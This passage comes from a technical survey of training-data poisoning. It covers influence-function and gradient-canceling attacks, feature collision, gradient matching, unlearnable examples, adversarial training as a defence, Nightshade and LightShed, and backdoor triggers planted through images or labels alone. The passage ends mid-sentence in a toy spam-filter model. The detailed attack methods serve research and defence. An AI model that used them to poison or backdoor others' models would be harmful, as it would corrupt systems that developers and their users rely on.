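Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear SVMs to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, using 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images for each pair. Adding one image to the training set raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. For 7 and 1, the search began with a 7 labelled "1" and straightened its lower part until it looked more like a 1.

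Each search begins with a randomly chosen example with the wrong label, so the error at the start of a run measures the effect of a random label flip. The error at the end was much higher, which means most of the harm came from the optimisation.

These numbers show the attack at its best, however. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that each was the best result from five starting points. When they averaged over random training sets and did not restart the search, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error. The classifiers also had far more features than training examples, so in many directions the clean data hardly constrained the boundary. The attacker also chose the poisoned point's label, whereas a spammer depends on the label a user gives the message.

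### The influence function

The 2012 derivation answers, for SVMs, a question that the influence function answers for estimators in general: how fast does the result change as one added point gains weight? Suppose a learner minimises an average loss $R(\theta)$ and arrives at $\hat\theta$. Adding a point $z$ with a small weight $\varepsilon$ moves the solution to a place where

$$\nabla R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta) = 0.$$

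At $\hat\theta$ the gradient of $R$ is zero, and nearby it is approximately $H(\theta - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how strongly the clean data resist a move in each direction. To first order, therefore,

$$\theta - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

The shift is the push of the new point divided by the resistance of the others.

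The mean minimises the squared loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. This loss has Hessian 1 and gradient $-(x-\hat\theta)$ at a point $x$, so the influence of the point is $x - \hat\theta$, which has no upper limit. The median minimises the absolute loss $|x-\theta|$, whose gradient is $+1$ or $-1$ however far away the point lies. For standard normal data, the average gradient is $2\Phi(\theta) - 1$. Its slope at the centre is twice the normal density, or about 0.80, so the influence of one point on the median is at most $1/0.80 \approx 1.25$.

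With 5% of the data poisoned, the formula gives a shift of $0.05 \times 1.25 \approx 0.063$ standard deviations, compared with the 0.066 found earlier by counting points. The approximation does not account for the clean data making up only 95% of the total, and dividing 0.063 by 0.95 to correct for this gives 0.066.

Classifiers can limit the influence of training points in a similar way. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues suggested replacing the hinge loss with one that levels off for badly misclassified points, so that no single point could have much effect on the classifier. But this makes the training problem non-convex, so it can have several local solutions and takes more computation to solve.

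Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the formula to modern classifiers. By the chain rule, adding a training point $z$ with weight $\varepsilon$ changes the loss on a test input $z_{\text{test}}$ by about

$$-\varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

In logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, training points with a high loss have more influence than points the model already classifies confidently and correctly. Points also have more influence when their gradients lie in a direction where the rest of the data vary little, because the other points constrain the model less in that direction.

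Inverting the Hessian takes a lot of computation for a model with thousands of parameters or more, so Koh and Liang used methods that need only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then checked the predictions by deleting training points and retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was still 0.86. On an SVM the formula failed at first, because the hinge loss consists of straight lines and has no curvature. Smoothing its corner brought the correlation to 0.95.

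Differentiating the formula with respect to the pixels of a training image shows how to alter that image to do the most harm, and Koh and Liang note that the resulting attack is mathematically equivalent to the one from 2012. They used it for a targeted attack on Inception, a large pretrained image network, after training only its final layer to tell dogs from fish with 900 pictures of each. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they looked for a change to a single training picture that would reverse the prediction, and they succeeded for 57%. With two altered pictures they reversed 77%, and with ten, all but one. In another test, altering a single training picture reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog.

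The changes were smaller than one step of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They worked because they changed the representation by a large amount, comparable to the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. Saving the image as an ordinary file would have erased the changes, so this version of the attack requires access to the data after loading. Koh and Liang also expected such attacks to become harder with more training examples. They trained only the final layer, which made their learner a logistic regression, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer trains a whole network on the poisoned data.

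### Attacks on the choice of features

Before training a classifier, developers often discard features that seem uninformative. Xiao, Biggio and Brown (2018), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, used gradients to attack this step. One of their targets was LASSO, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sizes of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and LASSO selects the features that remain. On malware detection data, inserting less than 5% poisoned examples made LASSO's selection almost random.

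An attacker needs few poisoned points to make LASSO select a feature that it only narrowly rejected. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a problem in which, with high probability, the sample contains exactly one such feature, and the clean points determine which one. An adaptive attacker can find this feature in the data and add a few points to get it selected. An oblivious attacker does not know which feature to promote, so the selection remains secure with high probability. Keeping the training data secret can therefore help in feature selection, though not in mean estimation.

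### Neural networks

The inverse-Hessian formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but neural network training rarely ends exactly at one. Muñoz-González et al. (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, instead differentiated through the training procedure. Every training step depends on the poisoned point, so the attacker can apply the chain rule to the whole sequence of steps. To save computation, their method runs the training steps in reverse. It works on neural networks and on problems with more than two classes. Poisoned points designed against one type of learner also harmed others.

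Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that such attacks were much less effective on larger training sets. Back-gradient optimisation had worked on a subset of 1,000 MNIST images. On the full data set, with 3 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, it reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network, a standard design for images, by only 0.09 percentage points after 2,153 hours of computing. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set but kept the poisoned share at 3%, both this attack and the 2012 attack weakened.

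They proposed a faster attack, which treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds. They trained a second network to turn real training images into poisoned ones all at once, instead of optimising them one at a time, and left the labels unchanged. The update for this network again multiplies gradients by an inverse Hessian. The attack took 75 hours against the same convolutional network and reduced its accuracy by 1.11 points.

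In 2023 the same researchers found a much stronger attack by changing the order of the steps. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first chose parameters $\theta$ that make the model perform badly. They then looked for poisoned points whose gradients at $\theta$ cancel those of the clean data, so that training has no reason to leave $\theta$. With $\varepsilon_d$ the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, the condition is

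$$g_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon_d\, g_{\text{poison}}(\theta) = 0,$$

where each $g$ is an average gradient. This "gradient canceling" attack does not have to simulate retraining while it searches.

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when $\varepsilon_d$ is 3%. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, and ResNet-18 is a deep network with 18 layers.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | Attack of 2022 | Gradient canceling |
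|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 | 13.73 |

On MNIST, every attack did less damage to the neural networks than to logistic regression. One likely reason is that networks are more flexible. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary between two classes, so a shift that accommodates a poisoned point also changes predictions far from it. A network can often fit an odd example while barely changing its other predictions. The results for label flips fit this explanation. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled examples as there were clean ones, the accuracy of the two MNIST networks fell by no more than 0.1 points. *Approaching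 the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) compares label-flipping attacks with attacks that corrupt the gradients themselves.

Parameters that ruin a network are not hard to find. In 2023 Lu and colleagues overwrote the convolutional network's parameters directly, changing them by half their overall size, and accuracy fell by 24.78 points. The 2022 attack had changed the parameters more, by 74%, but accuracy fell by only 1.11 points. But a poisoner can change the parameters only through training, and some parameter values take more poisoned points to reach than the attacker has.

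Logistic regression shows where this limit comes from. Let $t$ be an example's score, counted as positive if the classification is correct. The example's gradient, measured along the parameters themselves, is

$$\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

A misclassified example with $t=-2$ contributes $+1.76$, which pushes the parameters towards zero, while a correctly classified one with $t=2$ contributes $-0.24$ and pushes them outwards. No example can contribute less than about $-0.28$, because the contribution shrinks towards zero once the model classifies a point confidently. Suppose the attacker's chosen parameters misclassify 20% of the clean data and all scores have size 2. The clean average is then $0.2 \times 1.76 - 0.8 \times 0.24 \approx 0.16$. Each poisoned point offsets at most 0.28, so the attacker needs at least 58 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones.

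This threshold applies to a particular set of parameters, not to a given amount of damage. Halving all the parameters in the example leaves every prediction unchanged, but the clean average becomes negative and the threshold disappears. An attacker free to use inputs of any size could reach the halved parameters with any share of poisoned points. Squared loss has no threshold for any parameters, because a single point's gradient can be arbitrarily large in any direction.

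For neural networks, the condition on the final layer is necessary but may not be sufficient. The parameters that Lu and colleagues chose for the networks in the table had thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48, so reaching them would take roughly one to two and a half poisoned points for every clean one. Gradient canceling with 3% poisoning could not reach those parameters, yet on ResNet-18 it lowered accuracy by 13.73 percentage points, compared with the 21.69 that the chosen parameters would have produced. Earlier attacks were therefore weak partly because of their search methods, and a stronger search may do even more damage.

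Some of the new attack's strength came from pixel values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poisoned images to that range, the accuracy loss on the convolutional network fell from 9.55 to 5.87 percentage points, and the loss on logistic regression roughly halved. The attacker in these experiments also knew the training data and the type of model. Knowing the type of model can matter. In the 2022 attack, poisoned points designed against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, a quarter of the drop caused by points designed against that network. But points designed against the convolutional network worked about as well on the two simpler models as points made for them.

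## What if each training example may be changed only slightly?

Gradient canceling lost much of its strength when Lu and colleagues kept its pixel values within the range of real images. Many attackers work under a tighter limit on each picture, called the perturbation budget, because they want every poisoned picture to look ordinary. This limit is separate from the number of examples the attacker may change, so one attacker might rewrite ten images completely while another alters a million invisibly. Rose and Oprea (2026) treat the two limits as independent when they prove guarantees against poisoning in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*.

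### Measuring a change

Write the change to an image as a list $\delta$ of differences, one for each number in the image file. Four norms are in common use for measuring its size:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 = \#\{j : \delta_j \neq 0\}, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j|, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|.$$

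(The $\ell_0$ "norm" is a count, not strictly a norm.) A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 255. The table gives the sizes of two possible changes to such a picture.

| Change | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 3,072 | 24,576 | 443 | 8 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 765 | 442 | 255 |

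A faint pattern over the whole picture fits within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 but not an $\ell_0$ budget of 3. The reverse is true of a white dot. The two changes have nearly the same $\ell_2$ norm. An $\ell_1$ budget of 24,576 would allow the faint pattern or 32 white dots. Most work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm with a budget of 8, often written 8/255 because programs rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1.

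### A few large changes or many small ones

The contamination models described earlier limit the total variation distance between the clean data and the data the learner receives. This is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, however far it moves. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far it moves:

$$W_p(P, Q) = \Big(\inf_\gamma \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

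Here $d$ is the distance between two points, and $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing the points of $P$ with those of $Q$. For $p=1$ the result is the average distance moved under the best pairing. As $p$ grows it approaches $W_\infty$, the longest single move. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses $W_\infty$ to describe an attacker who may shift every example by up to a fixed distance. It sets the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the attack is always clean-label.

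The two kinds of limit affect the mean very differently. If each point $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \delta_i$, the mean moves by the average of the $\delta_i$, which is never longer than the longest $\delta_i$. An attacker who can move each point by at most $\rho$ can therefore shift the mean by at most $\rho$, even by changing every point. The table gives the largest possible shifts for standard normal data, in standard deviations.

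| Limit on the attacker | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 5% of the points | no limit | 0.126 |
| Move points by 0.1 on average | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Move no point by more than 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the limit is on the average move, the median does worse than the mean, because the attacker can use the whole budget to push the quarter of the points just above the centre up to 0.72. When the limit applies to each point, the median offers no more protection than the mean and needs more data. Trimming doesn't help either, because shifting every point by 0.1 produces an ordinary normal sample with no outliers.

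A learner can instead plan for every distribution close to the data it received. This is called distributionally robust optimisation, and it chooses the parameters with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, W(Q,\hat P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big),$$

where $\hat P$ is the received data. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the poisoned data lie within $\rho$ of the clean data, the clean data are among the distributions the learner has planned for.

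### Feature collision

Small changes to a few pictures can be enough for a targeted attack, because they can move the pictures' representations a long way, as they did in Koh and Liang's experiment. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a fish, the target $t$, for a dog. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary picture $b$ of a dog and look for the picture $x$ that minimises

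$$\lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f$ computes the representation. The first term pulls the picture's representation towards that of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. A person looking at the result sees a dog and labels it correctly. When a developer then trains the final layer, the boundary has to put this point on the dog side, and the fish, which lies almost on top of it, usually ends up there too.

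Shafahi and colleagues used the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang, again training only the final layer. Their attack with one poisoned picture succeeded in all 1,099 trials, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's single altered picture. The attack still succeeded every time with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2. Accuracy on the other test pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. However, the task suited the attack because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poisoned one.

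A single poisoned picture failed when researchers retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10. The early layers adjusted until the poisoned frog's representation was back among the other frogs, while the target aeroplane's stayed among the aeroplanes. To prevent this separation, the researchers used about 50 poisoned pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30% opacity. In a test with birds and dogs, about 60% of attacks then worked. Fifty pictures are only 0.1% of CIFAR-10, but a 30% blend can change a colour value by up to 76 levels, more than nine times the usual limit of 8. The network had also been trained on clean data first, so the poisoned pictures affected only its last rounds of training.

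### Gradient matching

If the attacker could put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the model directly towards the desired mistake. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imitate that push with correctly labelled pictures. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and $g_i$ the gradient for the $i$-th poisoned picture with its own label. The attacker picks pictures from the class the target should be mistaken for and adjusts their pixels, within the budget, to minimise

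$$1 - \frac{\big\langle g_t, \sum_i g_i\big\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\big\lVert \sum_i g_i\big\rVert}.$$

This quantity is zero when the combined gradient of the poisoned pictures points in exactly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target. Only the direction has to match, because gradients vary greatly in size during training.

The attacker computes these gradients on one network already trained on clean data, while the victim's network starts from random parameters that change as it trains, so the match may not carry over. But in a test on ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while on clean data it was negative after an early phase. Developers also randomly crop and flip training pictures, which disturbs the match. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the pictures poisoned and a budget of 16, cropping and flipping lowered the success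 rate from 100% to 32.5%. Simulating these changes while designing the poisoned pictures raised it to 91%.

Geiping and colleagues then attacked networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With 0.05% of the pictures poisoned and a budget of 8, they made ResNet-18 misclassify the target as intended in 80% of attempts. Designing the poisoned pictures took under four hours on one graphics processor. The attack was weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose networks the attacker cannot inspect. With a budget of 32, the attacker's label came first in one run out of five.

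The poisoned pictures' representations lay among those of clean pictures, so filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise and limits how much any one example can contribute, reduced the attack's success rate. But bringing that rate below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### The 2021 benchmark

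High success rates like these depended heavily on the test conditions. In the benchmark *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020; conference version 2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reran several attacks under settings close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision's success rate started at 92%. It fell to 51% when the victim used a standard optimiser with random crops and flips, and to 7% when the target photograph was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. The last result matters for attacks on physical objects, because a camera rarely captures an object twice from exactly the same angle.

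They also tested the convex polytope attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). Different networks compute different representations, so a collision in the attacker's network may not occur in the victim's. This attack surrounds the target with several poisoned representations instead of relying on one. Its success rate fell from 88% to 19% with the standard optimiser, crops and flips. Some of the original "clean-label" pictures were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

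Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared the attacks under the same rules, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 and randomly chosen targets. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1% of the training images. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The "bullseye" attack is a convex polytope attack that keeps the target at the centre of the poisoned representations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

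| Attack | CIFAR-10, final layer, known network | CIFAR-10, final layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | not run | not run | 26 | 32 |

Two clean-label backdoor attacks never had a success rate above 10%. Only gradient matching worked reasonably often on both data sets when the victim trained from scratch, though it still failed in most trials. Its result on CIFAR-10 is an average over three network designs. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same test, they succeeded in 45% of trials when the victim used the same design they had used to make the poisoned pictures, and in 8% when it used VGG11, a quite different design. Making the pictures with six networks of three types raised the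 VGG11 figure to 35%. An attacker with more computing power can therefore partly make up for not knowing the victim's network.

The benchmark also showed that an attack's strength does not depend only on the poisoned share of the training set. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that share at 1% and varied the size of the set, success rates changed considerably, with no consistent trend across attacks.

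### Perturbing every example

Someone who controls a whole data set can do far more damage with the same budget, and may be the data's rightful owner. For example, a photographer or a social media company might want to publish pictures that people can enjoy but nobody can use to train a model.

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) add noise that makes each picture too easy to classify. They train a network for a few steps, adjust the noise to lower the network's loss further, and repeat until the network makes almost no errors on the noisy pictures. Because the noise already predicts the label, a model trained on these pictures has a loss close to zero. The gradient is then also close to zero, so training barely changes the parameters and the model learns little about what the pictures show. With a budget of 8 on every CIFAR-10 picture, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean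 test pictures fell from about 95% to 20%.

The effect nearly disappears if some of the data stay clean. With noise on 80% of the pictures, accuracy was 87%, slightly above the 84% from training on the clean 20% alone. Noisy pictures contribute little, but they do not stop the model from learning from the clean ones. That may be enough for a person who wants to hide from a face recognition system. When Huang and colleagues added noise to all the training pictures of 50 people among more than 10,000, the system recognised those 50 in only 16% of clean test pictures, compared with 86% for everyone else. Face verification, which compares two pictures directly, still worked well on the 50, because the network had learned useful facial features from the other people's pictures.

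A second method makes the pictures misleading by turning them into adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. These are usually used for evasion, but Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, turn every training picture into one and keep its original label. With a budget of 8, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Random noise of the same size left it at 90.5%. On ImageNet, pushing each class towards a chosen other class with a budget of only 4 reduced accuracy from 67% to 3.6%.

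The changes work because they add features that the first network, which was used to design them, associates with another class. A new network trained on a picture of a hen altered towards "ostrich" learns to associate ostrich features with the label "hen". Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling each altered picture with the class the first network assigned to it. Models trained on the relabelled pictures did almost as well on clean tests as models trained on clean pictures.

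Huang and colleagues had reported that such error-maximising noise, made separately for each picture, did not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues used 250 optimisation steps, compared with 20 in the earlier test, and simulated crops and flips. A weaker search may explain the earlier result, although neither experiment isolates the cause.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Tao and colleagues use a simple model to show how changes this small can do great harm. Each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature with average $y$, and many weak features with average $0.01y$. Every feature also has noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but with 40,000 of them and the strong feature, the best classifier is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02 can change the average of every weak feature from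 $0.01y$ to $-0.01y$. The best classifier for the poisoned data then gives every weak feature a weight of the wrong sign and is right on only 9% of clean inputs. Each weak feature moves by only 0.02, but the whole shift has an $\ell_2$ length of $0.02 \times \sqrt{40{,}000} = 4$.

Adversarial training counters this. At each training step, it searches for the change within a budget that most increases the loss on each example, then trains the model on the changed version. Developers use it mainly against evasion. Unlike training on adversarial poisons, whose changes stay fixed, it recomputes the changes as the model learns. In the simple model, adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature, since a change of that size can reverse any of the weak ones. This classifier is right 84% of the time.

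Tao and colleagues prove a more general result. Whenever the poisoned data lie within the budget of the clean data,

$$\text{loss on clean data} \;\le\; \text{adversarial loss on poisoned data}.$$

Adversarial training is the distributionally robust optimisation described above, with $W_\infty$ as the distance, so it minimises an upper bound on the loss on the clean distribution. The developer has to guess the attacker's budget. If the guess is too low, the bound no longer holds, and if it is too high, the bound may be too loose to be useful. In Huang and colleagues' own test, adversarial training raised accuracy on unlearnable CIFAR-10 pictures to 79%, well below the 95% from clean data. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy somewhat even on unpoisoned data.

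*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduces noise designed to keep the adversarial training loss low too, so that a model trained this way again has little to learn. By the theorem, such noise can succeed only if the developer uses too small a budget or if a low adversarial loss on the training pictures fails to carry over to new ones.

### Tools for people who publish pictures

People who protect their pictures this way cannot update the noise in copies that others have already saved, while a developer can wait for a better way to remove it. Fawkes, a 2020 tool that used feature collisions to hide faces from recognition systems, worked against classifiers trained on small data sets, but Goldblum and colleagues report that later tests found it ineffective against real-world systems.

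Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, applies feature collision to models that generate pictures from text. It alters a picture of a dog so that an image encoder represents it much like a cat, while the caption still says "dog". A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to generate cats when a user asks for dogs. Nightshade limits the change using a measure of how different two pictures look to people, rather than an $\ell_p$ norm. It needs relatively few poisoned pictures because even a huge training set may contain only a modest number of pictures of any one concept.

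In 2025 Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that learns what Nightshade's changes look like from examples made with the public tool. It detected nearly all the protected pictures in their tests and could then subtract most of the protection. The method needs such examples, and developers can make them with any protection tool that is released to the public.

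## How does a backdoor enter through the training data?

Feature collision and gradient matching need careful optimisation because the attacker cannot change the target photograph. A backdoor attacker can alter the test input as well as the training data, which makes the task much easier. The attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain, and only has to make the model associate it with one label.

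### A trigger and a false label

In the basic attack, the attacker takes some ordinary pictures, pastes the trigger onto each one, labels them all as the class the attacker wants the model to wrongly predict, and adds them to the training set. The pictures have little else in common, so the easiest way for a network to fit the false labels is to treat the trigger as a sign of that class. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't weaken the association, and accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes.

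In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested a backdoor attack on MNIST. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean picture. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, was always at least 99.91%. In similar networks, they found first-layer filters that detected the trigger.

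They then tested the attack on road signs, with a yellow square as the trigger. The backdoored network read 90% of the stop signs carrying the square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. It also misread a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on the sign.

Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a dishonest contractor training a network for a customer, who could therefore change the training settings as well as the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by adding pictures to the training data, even without knowing the model or the existing data. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people.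 After they added 57 pictures of various people with a pair of sunglasses drawn on, all labelled with the name of one target person, the system identified about 90% of faces with those sunglasses as the target, but other glasses did not have this effect.

The 57 poisoned pictures were about 0.01% of the training set, but that figure understates the size of the attack, because the system trained on an equal number of pictures of each person in every pass through the data. The average person had fewer than 470 pictures, so if the target was typical, more than a tenth of the pictures under that name were poisoned.

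Real glasses worked less reliably than drawn ones. Five friends of the researchers posed in a pair of sunglasses. For two of them, 40 poisoned pictures were enough to pass as the target from every angle tested. The other three did not always pass even with 200.

### Changing only the image

The false labels are a weakness, because a person who looks at the poisoned pictures can see that the labels are wrong. An attacker might instead paste the trigger only onto pictures that already belong to the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) found that this mostly fails. On CIFAR-10, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class. A network that can recognise a bird by its shape can label the picture correctly without learning the pattern in the corner.

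Turner and colleagues solved this by making the pictures harder for the network to recognise before adding the trigger. In one version, they used a generative network, which produces realistic images, to blend each picture slightly towards another class. In a more effective version, they turned each picture into an adversarial example with an $\ell_2$ budget of 300. For comparison, changing every colour value by 8 levels gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 443. A person still sees a bird, but the network cannot rely on the bird's features and uses the trigger instead. To check this, they removed the trigger from the poisoned pictures and found that the network's loss on them stayed high throughout training.

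Random crops and flips during training made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Copying the trigger into all four corners made the attack stronger than it was without crops and flips. The results also vary with the dataset. *HaS-Nets* (2020), which proposes a defence, tested the version of the attack based on a generative network, with a quarter of the target class poisoned. Without the defence, the success rate was 93% on CIFAR-10 but 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

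A careful inspector might still notice the trigger in the training data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of that data by using feature collision. The attacker changes each colour value of a picture from the target class by less than 16 levels, so that its representation moves close to that of a picture from another class with the trigger pasted on. While searching for these changes, the attacker varies the pictures from the other class and the position of the trigger, so that the attack works on new pictures and with the trigger in any position. In a test with two classes, accuracy on new pictures with the trigger fell from 98% to 40%.

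Previous hidden-trigger attacks used feature collision and relied on the victim downloading a network and leaving its earlier layers unchanged. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report that this approach fails when the victim trains a network from scratch. They used gradient matching instead, retrained their own network while designing the poisoned pictures, and describe the result as the first hidden-trigger attack to work in that setting.

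### Changing only the labels

Developers often own their pictures but pay anonymous workers online to label them. A group of dishonest workers could change the labels but not the pictures. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in the training set.

The attacker first trains a network on ordinary backdoor data, with triggers and false labels, and saves its parameters at many points during training. For each saved point, the attacker searches for labels that would make a training step on clean pictures move the parameters in nearly the same way as the backdoor data did. These labels can be fractional, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. The attacker then flips the labels of the pictures for which the labels found in the search most strongly favour a wrong class. Flipping the labels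 of pictures that already resemble the trigger is simpler but works less well.

Jha and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" network to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher" on clean pictures. An ordinary backdoor rarely passes to the student, because the teacher behaves normally on clean pictures. One backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time in the teacher but only 0.2% of the time in the student. But the student does acquire the backdoor when the attacker designs the teacher's outputs using the search for fractional labels.

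The table compares these attacks. The tasks differ, so it does not rank them.

| What the attacker changes | Task | Poisoned examples | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and label | Face recognition, sunglasses | 57 of about 600,000 (0.01%) | 97.5–98.0%, was 97.8% | about 90% |
| Image, visible trigger | CIFAR-10, no crops or flips | 75 of 50,000 (0.15%) | 87%, no visible change | over 50% for half the classes |
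| Image, hidden trigger | Two ImageNet classes | 100 of 1,700 (5.9%) | 98.2%, was 99.3% | about 60% |
| Label only | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 of 50,000 (2%) | 1.8 points lower | 99.4% |

Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 images for a very successful attack on CIFAR-10 when they added triggers and false labels. Attackers who can change only the image or only the label generally have to poison more examples or accept a lower success rate.

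### Why accuracy guarantees miss the trigger

A limit on the error rate over clean inputs, even one that holds under strong contamination, gives little protection against a trigger, and a short calculation shows how little. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a classifier is wrong on at most a share $\eta$ of inputs from the clean distribution, and that a share $p$ of those inputs happen to contain the trigger. All the errors could fall on the triggered inputs, so the theorem implies only that

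$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{trigger}) \le \eta / p.$$

If $\eta$ is 1% and the trigger occurs in one input in a million, the right-hand side is 10,000, which places no limit on a probability. To guarantee that the classifier is right on at least half the triggered inputs, $\eta$ would have to be one in two million or less. For the bright pixel on MNIST, $p$ is zero, so no value of $\eta$ would give a guarantee.

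Testing is also likely to miss a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 ordinary inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it.

### A toy model

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. A developer trains a linear spam filter by least squares, with the label $+1$ for legitimate mail and $-1$ for spam. Each message has ordinary features $x$ and one further feature $z$, which is 1 if the message contains a certain invented word and 0 if not. None of the $n$ clean messages contain the word. The attacker adds $m$ ordinary spam messages that do, all labelled as legitimate. The developer minimises

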